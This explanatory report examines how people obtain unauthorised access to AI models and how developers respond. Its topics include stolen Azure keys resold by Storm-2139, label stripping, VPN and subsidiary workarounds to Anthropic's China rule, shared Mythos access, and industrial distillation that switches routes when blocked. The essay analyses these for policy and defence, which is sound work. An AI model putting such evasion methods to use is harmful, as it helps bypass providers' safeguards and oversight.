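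Microsoft advises customers to check code for keys before publishing it, monitor who has access to keys, replace them regularly and avoid storing them unencrypted. For software in live use, it recommends replacing keys with access based on identities and roles. Yet Microsoft says in its complaint that keys are the default on most Azure services. It seems unfair to make customers who kept the default setting bear the whole loss, even if they handled the key carelessly.

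US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. An AI provider that can charge customers for tokens that thieves use has a weaker reason, though it still loses the computing power if the victim refuses to pay. A rule that made providers share losses above a customer's normal spending would strengthen that incentive. It would also need to guard against customers who falsely claim theft to avoid paying for their own use.

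### Services under a criminal brand

Criminals also sell AI services under their own brands, sometimes as models supposedly built for crime. Training anything close to a frontier model costs far more than a small criminal group is likely to have, so the product is more plausibly someone else's model under a new name, either a commercial model the seller accesses through an account or an open-weight model the seller runs.

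Storm-2139 disguised a commercial model in this way. Its users saw the group's own interface, while DALL-E made the images on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft attaches to the images a label called Content Credentials, which records the service that made them. Microsoft says the group's software could replace this label with its own. The original labels still helped investigators trace many of the images they found.

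There is a market for such products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in late 2025 to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. But an advertisement for a new criminal model is poor evidence of a new capability, since the seller may have changed only the name and the model's instructions.

The model behind the brand also determines who can stop the service. If the service uses a commercial developer's model, the developer can close the seller's accounts, and the service fails until the seller finds others. If the seller runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there is no account to close, and the authorities have to target the service's website, its payments or the people running it.

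### What each defence detects

It is best to catch a stolen key before anyone uses it. Microsoft describes automated tools that look for leaked credentials and flag keys unused for months. Searching public code can find keys that customers published by accident, but not keys that were stolen from private systems and never posted publicly. Microsoft doesn't know where all of Storm-2139's keys came from, so it is hard to say how many such a search would have caught.

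Limits on a key reduce what a thief can do with it, though they don't detect theft. A key that worked only with text models could not have produced the celebrity images. A hard spending limit would have stopped the million-dollar theft early, but it could also shut down the victim's own product on an unusually busy day.

A spending alert avoids that risk but works only if someone responds. Charges of nearly $1 million in eight hours average about $2,000 a minute, so even an alert with a generous threshold would go off almost immediately. If it reaches an unattended inbox at night, each hour of delay costs the company about $125,000. Alerts are also useless against serious misuse that involves little spending. Ostrel's questions about its card terminal might cost a few dollars, and a thief asking for help with a weapon might spend less.

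Anomaly detection compares activity with what is normal for the account, so it can detect changes that barely affect the bill. Microsoft's examples are a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, or from a place the user could not have reached since the previous sign-in. These signals are more useful for accounts used by people than for API keys, because a company's software may legitimately send requests from rented servers at any hour. The content of requests and outputs can reveal more. An insurer's account that suddenly produces sexual images is easy to flag, and prohibited content alerted Microsoft to Storm-2139. But if the victim is a software company and the thief resells access to programmers, the buyers' requests may look much like the company's own.

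Developers can revoke a stolen key only after they learn of the theft, and speed matters because thieves can put a key on sale within minutes. Revoking one key does not stop a seller who has others. Microsoft revoked the first Storm-2139 key soon after discovering it, but according to the complaint, the misuse lasted from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft says the misuse would have continued if it had not invalidated and replaced the affected customers' credentials. The group also allegedly targeted other companies' AI services, so revoking every stolen Microsoft key might have pushed some users to another developer's model. Developers could respond faster if they told one another which resale services were using stolen keys.

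Sign-up fraud controls are designed to detect fake customers, so they miss the theft of existing accounts. They do work against sellers who create accounts in bulk. Microsoft says that Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based operation, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and that legal action and better detection cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. Storm-2139 did not need fake accounts. As they become harder to create, other resellers will have more reason to buy stolen ones.

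## Affiliates, cloud marketplaces and contractors that pass access on

A customer that deliberately gives someone else access, or uses a model for something the developer meant to forbid, has strong reasons not to tell the developer, unlike the victim of a stolen key, who has strong reasons to help stop the misuse. The customer's account is real, it pays its bills, and its traffic may look ordinary. The documented cases involve foreign subsidiaries, cloud companies, a testing contractor and a defence supplier, and in some of them it is unclear whether anyone broke a rule.

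### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's ownership rule, announced on 4 September 2025, bans organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" by entities in regions where Anthropic does not sell. The announcement gives ownership of more than 50% as one case the ban covers.

News coverage mostly reduced the rule to that threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as an end to sales to companies with majority Chinese ownership. Under the rule's wording, the test is control, and a holding above 50% is one way to meet it. If a Chinese company held 40% of an affiliate's shares and could appoint most of its board, Anthropic could reasonably refuse the affiliate. A joint venture split 50–50 falls short of the threshold, so its status depends on who controls it.

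Indirect ownership is harder to judge. Suppose Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company, owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Ostrel has a majority of the votes at both levels, but multiplying the two shares gives it only a 36% stake in the Dublin firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how to calculate indirect ownership. The US Treasury, whose sanctions rule applies at 50% or more, counts majority holdings at each level and would treat the Dublin firm as Ostrel's. Anthropic's emphasis on control suggests the same answer.

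Anthropic's rule was new in restricting customers by ownership. Semafor called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had already blocked API traffic from China in 2024. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The older location limits still apply alongside the ownership rule, and they affect companies not suspected of serving Beijing. Goldman Sachs withdrew Claude from its Hong Kong staff, and a few months later JPMorgan removed it from the list of models its staff there may use. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, attributes JPMorgan's decision to Anthropic's licensing terms. The ownership rule doesn't apply to either bank because both are American, but Anthropic doesn't sell in Hong Kong.

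### How Ant and ByteDance reached Claude

Some Chinese companies were less careful than the banks. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that several had kept using Claude despite the rule. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises the report. Ant, the payments group affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from. Other companies had foreign subsidiaries buy Claude through clouds such as Microsoft's Azure.

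In Ant's case, a company held the account. If Ant's Singapore entity signed up under its own name, a search of corporate records might have been enough to identify its owner. ByteDance's engineers held their accounts as individuals, so Anthropic had no ownership to check under its ownership rule. Their link to ByteDance may have appeared only in ByteDance's expense records.

According to the Free Press Journal, the practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not US or Chinese law. Anthropic could therefore close accounts, but it couldn't count on prosecutors in either country to help. Ant had already responded in June to a related report about its purchases of AI models through Azure, saying that it develops its own models and does not rely on outside ones for its core products, according to The Standard's *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models*. That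 could be true even if Ant's programmers used Claude every day, because a coding assistant is not part of the product.

In response to the July report, Anthropic said it prohibits using Claude in unsupported regions and "facilitating access" there, and that it works with partners to find and ban offending accounts. It also said it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic has also blocked payments from Chinese banks, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that it can require government ID from the holders of accounts it finds suspicious.

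Anthropic also looks at the time zone set on a user's computer, which is weak evidence by itself. Singapore and Beijing keep the same time, so the hour on the clock could not distinguish Ant's staff in the two places. A computer set to a Chinese time zone might also belong to a legitimate customer's employee on a business trip.

Anthropic did some of the detection inside its own product. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the code was an experiment started in March to combat account abuse. Alibaba responded by banning its employees from using Claude Code, which Anthropic's terms already prohibited. The episode may still have reduced trust in Anthropic among permitted customers, who had not expected a programming tool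 to run checks on them.

### When a developer and a cloud both sell the model

A company can often buy the same model from its developer or from a cloud provider, and the two sellers may check different things. Anthropic's rules cover a direct customer's location and ownership. On Amazon's Bedrock, the account and billing address must be in a country that Anthropic supports, according to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?*. First-time customers must also fill in a form about their intended use, once per account or once for a whole organisation. AWS's instructions don't mention who owns the customer.

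Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its marketplace for AI models. It requires a paid subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells, and it limits Claude to certain kinds of business customer. It excludes free trials, student accounts and subscriptions bought through Microsoft's resellers. Excluding resellers removes one layer between Microsoft and the user. Microsoft is vague about ownership in its instructions, warning only that Anthropic's policy on supported regions "may apply".

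Anthropic's ownership rule also covers cloud customers, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported when the rule came out. If Ostrel's Singapore subsidiary opens a cloud account with a genuine Singapore billing address and describes its plans honestly, it could pass all the cloud provider's published checks and still break Anthropic's terms. A customer that fails one seller's checks can try the other seller, so two sets of checks are no stricter than the weaker set unless the sellers share what they find.

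Microsoft tells Claude customers that it will share their contact information and transaction details with Anthropic, which could use these to investigate a subsidiary's owners. When Claude first appeared in Microsoft Foundry, it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure under Anthropic's data terms, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A newer option runs it on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported that even there, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff. On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, Anthropic no longer receives customers' traffic, even for Fable 5.

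Giving the developer more visibility can put off legitimate buyers. A consultant who works with Dutch financial firms said that one client, a large bank, does not allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handle data.

OpenAI does not sell directly in China, but Chinese companies can buy its models from Microsoft, whose partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy there. ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly for OpenAI models, and is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Ant, Meituan and Tencent are also customers.

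No one appears to be breaking any terms when Microsoft sells Chinese companies access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sells only to established companies and monitors use automatically, but it doesn't give Chinese customers extra scrutiny, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*. It keeps the models out of its Chinese data centers for fear of theft, so customers use the internet to reach models hosted in places such as Singapore. OpenAI has privately complained that Microsoft does too little to stop Chinese firms from copying the models. This suggests that OpenAI knows about these sales and worries about them, but gave up much of its power to stop them when it partnered with Microsoft.

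In July, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, The Next Web reported in *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The list did not make the sales illegal. Alibaba is asking a US court to remove it from the list.

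OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It prefers to sell where it can enforce safeguards and to act on what customers do. In June it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after it detected what looked like distillation. This approach lets a harmless subsidiary keep its access, but it works only if harmful conduct is visible, and much of the copying may be done before anyone notices. Anthropic's rule can block a customer before it sends any requests, but only if Anthropic learns who owns the customer. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to keep the most advanced models from Chinese firms wherever those firms log in.

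For now, a Chinese subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can often buy a strong model in its own name from one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's rule may therefore do little to limit the AI capabilities these companies can get, except for tasks where Claude is clearly better.

### A contractor with access to Mythos

Ownership checks don't help when the problem is one person at an approved company. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and withheld it from general release. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, mainly so they could find and fix software flaws. A handful of users in a private online forum gained access the day the model was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

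One of them worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The contractor therefore had legitimate access, and its worker helped people whom neither company had approved. Whatever the contractor's contract said, Anthropic had restricted Mythos to organisations it had chosen, which did not include the private forum.

Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned of the breach from journalists. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, or whether it had cut the group off.

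The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim that the group had access, but could not show everything it had done with Mythos. The assurance that the group had done nothing dangerous came from an anonymous source. Logs of the group's requests would be better evidence of what it did, if Anthropic or the vendor kept them.

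Customers who wanted the same model through Foundry faced tighter control. Microsoft let Anthropic alone decide on each applicant, and required users to sign in through Microsoft's identity system instead of using an API key. The sign-in requirement would stop a thief who had only a key, but it offers less protection against an authorised person who shares access.

The list of approved customers also understates how many people can reach a restricted model, because developers often hire outside companies to do part of the testing before release. Their testers may need the model before its safeguards are finished, or with some of them turned off. Vetting a testing company reveals little about each of its workers, so the developer also has to limit what any one worker can do and watch for use that doesn't fit the assignment.

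### OpenAI's military ban and Microsoft's contract

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. WIRED reported in March 2026, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Pentagon nevertheless experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The Pentagon's contract was with Microsoft, which had supplied it with software for decades and had broad rights to sell OpenAI's technology.

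Some OpenAI employees found out about the tests at the time, according to WIRED. But OpenAI and Microsoft both maintained that OpenAI's policy had never applied to Azure OpenAI, whose customers accepted Microsoft's terms. If so, the Pentagon broke no rule, but anyone who concluded from OpenAI's policy that the US military couldn't use its models was wrong.

In an October 2023 presentation to the Defense Department, Microsoft suggested using OpenAI's DALL-E to help train battlefield software, The Intercept reported in April 2024. Microsoft described this as a potential use that had not gone ahead. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had not discussed such uses with US defence agencies.

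OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 but still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. There is no good evidence that the Azure tests caused the change. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI its own contract, worth up to $200 million, so OpenAI was now negotiating directly with a user it had known mainly through Microsoft.

### Claude on Palantir's platform

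Anthropic never completely banned military use. In 2024 it began to make exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to let them lawfully analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its prohibitions on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. That November it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company with large defence contracts, to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir offered the model inside its own software, on systems cleared for secret information.

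A reseller can pass a developer's conditions on to the government. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers who purchase through the reseller Carahsoft require both the customer and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy and its policy on supported regions. The developer may still be unable to observe whether they comply, especially on a classified network.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not confirm this and said that any use had to comply with its policies. A government official told reporters that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Neither account suggests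 that Anthropic could have found the answer in its own logs.

It remains unclear whether the operation broke a term. The press reports did not establish what Claude did, and summarising documents beforehand would raise different questions from selecting targets. Anthropic's exceptions for government customers were also not fully public.

By then Anthropic also had its own Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, and the two sides were arguing about its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and DW traces the breakdown in Anthropic's relationship with the government to that refusal.

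On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for suppliers it linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened sales through intermediaries too, because defence contractors such as Palantir would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law.

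### Whether a vendor may limit lawful government use

The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should decide what the military may do. Unlike a president, Anthropic's leaders don't answer to voters. The company that builds a fighter jet doesn't choose its missions, and a commander can't pause mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves. A vague term might also make officers hesitate over a legal use. These concerns are stronger when the term comes through a contractor, because the people relying on the model may never have negotiated that term.

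Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and was asking for two narrow exceptions. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would therefore not rule out the surveillance he feared.

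The Pentagon's case is strong against a supplier that approves or rejects operations one at a time, but much weaker against written limits that both sides can read before they sign. A government that dislikes those limits can usually buy something else. The US government can also try to compel a sale under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise national defence contracts. The Pentagon threatened in February to use that law against Anthropic. Refusing to buy from a supplier is very different from coercing it, or from punishing it by telling other companies not to use its products. Still, a limit adopted by every capable supplier would constrain an elected government much more than one company's refusal does, and the developers' reply does not fully address this.

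The Pentagon had an alternative within hours, when OpenAI announced on the evening of 27 February that it had agreed to supply its models for classified work. The agreement permitted all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by running the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff. Critics doubted that the contract's references to existing law would restrain the government much, and OpenAI soon added more explicit language on surveillance.

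### An Israeli unit that changed clouds

A government customer can also switch suppliers after it has broken the rules. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

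Israel's defence ministry was the customer, and Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from opening the files, so its investigators relied on business records such as accounts, emails and internal documents. These records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

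By then Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the archive. The Guardian's sources said that as much as 8,000 terabytes had left the Dutch data center within days of the first story, and that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment at the time. The report described only a plan, so it doesn't establish that Amazon accepted the data or knew what it was.

The case is mainly about storage, though losing Microsoft's AI services may have hurt the unit more than losing disk space. The unit reportedly moved 8,000 terabytes before Microsoft acted. A customer that only sends requests to a model has much less to move. It may have to rewrite some software and test the new model's answers, but it could be working again in days if another supplier accepts it.

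## Copying a restricted model through its outputs

An AI lab with a few weeks' access to a restricted model can use the model's answers to train one of its own. The lab keeps the new model even if the developer later closes every account the lab used. Developers call this method distillation and openly use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The current dispute is over labs that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms, often through fraudulent accounts.

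### How distillation works

Distillation involves a teacher, the stronger model, and a student, which is usually already a working language model. A lab writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the teacher. It keeps the good answers. For programming tasks, it can run the code and keep only what works.

The lab then trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. At each point the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer consisting of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

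$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the student's parameters. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer new prompts of the same kind more as the teacher would.

A developer that distils its own model can see the probability the model assigned to every possible token, which carries more information than the single token it output. An outsider usually gets only the text, and so needs more answers to learn the same amount.

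The number of answers can still be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

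Labs collect more than finished answers. Many models reason at length before they answer, and developers often hide that reasoning, partly because it would teach a student model how to solve problems as well as the solutions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers and to grade answers against set criteria. A lab can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. A student trained this way isn't copying text, so it could in principle outperform its teacher on a particular task.

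The student mostly learns what the examples show, so a lab that collects answers about programming shouldn't expect much improvement in medicine. The student may also be too small to learn everything the teacher can do. Asia Times reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The lab also has to build or obtain a capable student first, which takes chips and engineers.

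### Why a copy outlasts the account

A developer can end a relay customer's access by closing the account behind it, but it cannot delete answers that someone has already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese developers are attracted by the ability to reuse the answer to one expensive query. A lab can train new models on saved answers long after the developer has withdrawn the model that produced them.

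The student model can then help train other models. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, MiniMax, a Chinese lab accused of distillation, claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Other labs can also learn from a student model if its developer publishes its methods or weights. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites research describing this kind of spread within China and argues that sanctions on a few named labs would not easily curb it.

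A developer therefore has to notice distillation while the lab is still collecting answers. A project that needs only 5,000 answers could finish within days on a handful of ordinary accounts, and its traffic would probably look like a busy customer's. Larger campaigns give the developer more to detect.

### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

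| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the lab to the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its public product plans |

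Anthropic said it also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, heard from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the matches. Even when metadata identifies who sent a request, it may not show what they did with the answer.

The evidence that a lab was training on Claude's answers is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The switch alone doesn't prove distillation, because programmers also rush to try new models, but it does show that a developer can't count on a new model staying uncopied for long after launch.

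Anthropic also described one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. It didn't say how many of those accounts were among the 24,000. If most of them were, one reseller supplied much of the labs' access, and the accuracy of Anthropic's count of the labs' exchanges depends on how well it separated them from other customers' requests.

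In June, Anthropic made a larger allegation in a letter to two senators on the Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of using almost 25,000 fake accounts to query Claude over 28.8 million times. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Anthropic, which called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

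Spread evenly, those exchanges come to about 640,000 a day but only 26 a day per account, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. Per-account limits would therefore catch little of such a campaign unless some accounts were much busier than average. Anthropic would instead have to look for what the accounts had in common.

Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to publicise the campaign. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with export controls on advanced American computing power. Still, the allegation has some support from a competitor, because OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba that month over suspected distillation.

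### What 150,000 and 13 million exchanges can show

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total of 16 million exchanges, which is often quoted without a breakdown. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are strong evidence of organised, sustained use but weaker evidence of how much it copied, because the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that it also used Claude Code for its own software development. If a typical coding task took 50 requests, 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks, some of which might have been ordinary office work.

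DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could not have made up much of its training data. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, while DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. But labs usually add a teacher model's answers late in training, when a small, well-chosen set can have a large effect. DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples, according to its paper on R1, its reasoning model. On that scale, 150,000 exchanges could matter a good deal for one skill, if they were good examples and DeepSeek used them.

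Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, similar in size to DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February, OpenAI told Congress in a letter quoted by Defense One (2026) that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was disguising its attempts in new ways.

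### The White House memo and the September advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaint on 23 April, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation. He named no companies, but promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. In July, when he accused Moonshot of covertly copying Claude Fable 5, he also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

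On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in joint advisory AA26-251A that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, relays and gateways that strip out information about the user. According to the agencies, the companies' systems automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies also described premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among employees. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares the discipline of these operations to that of a commercial production system.

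The agencies were more specific than Kratsios. They listed American models that each company allegedly copied and the skills it wanted, but gave readers little they could use to check those lists. They also repeated parts of Anthropic's February account, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so their advisory isn't fully independent confirmation of that account.

Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and several others, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but models released after January 2025 can't have been used to train the original R1.

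The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. Distilling it would not require a fraudulent account or break a regional ban. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed models whose outputs Moonshot used, and did not always separate forbidden uses from permitted ones.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That seems a fair warning about the figure, which by DeepSeek's own account covered only the final training run, not earlier research. The agencies did not offer a corrected figure.

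They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this means only that the government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that instruct companies to distil American models.

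### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The agencies recommended three defences. Developers should look for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits or subscriptions carrying a whole company's traffic. They should compare their findings with those of other developers, cloud providers and gateways. They should also subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning or varying the style.

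Altered answers could make distillation less profitable even when a developer can't identify every account. If suspected copiers knew which accounts received altered answers, they could switch to others. The agencies therefore recommended that developers keep the alterations secret but tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

If answers are weakened secretly, a legitimate company that sends thousands of similar requests may be mistaken for a distiller and could pay full price for worse answers, with almost no way to find out. Relays make such mistakes harder to avoid, because students and programmers share accounts with the labs. Those customers are also breaking Anthropic's terms, but a student who receives a deliberately weakened answer may put it in a research paper. Weakening answers secretly may also soon stop working against the best-organised labs, which the agencies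 say already test answer quality to detect countermeasures.

Cooperation between developers would probably produce fewer mistakes than secretly altering answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (WYSU, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). He thought sharing information among the labs could help.

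Just Security reports that, as of April, American developers shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. US antitrust agencies addressed a similar worry in 2014 by saying that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A comparable statement on distillation would be an easy first step. It would help most with sharing narrow facts, such as the payment details and internet addresses of fraudulent accounts, which developers can exchange without discussing prices or products.

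### Whether distillation explains the narrowing gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The September advisory similarly calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

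The Chinese government has mostly disputed the accusation. After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. None of these replies addresses the specific accounts that Anthropic says it traced.

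Neither government has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed. Just Security's article favours sanctions on the labs but concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any one lab. A good estimate would require training the same student model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and comparing the results. The Chinese labs could do this, but they have no obvious reason to publish their findings.

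The agencies allege that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Because of the June suspension, Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary public access to Fable 5 before the release. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared lab could gather a lot of data in that time and use it in the last stage of training. But Moonshot must have built the basis of K3 earlier, perhaps with help from older American models.

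It is also unclear how much of the gap has closed. Stanford researchers wrote in the spring of 2026 that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", while Representative Pat Harrigan in October put the American lead at six to 12 months. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote in his memo that distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks, which may be one reason these assessments differ. If he is right, distillation may have improved the models' test scores more than their actual capabilities.

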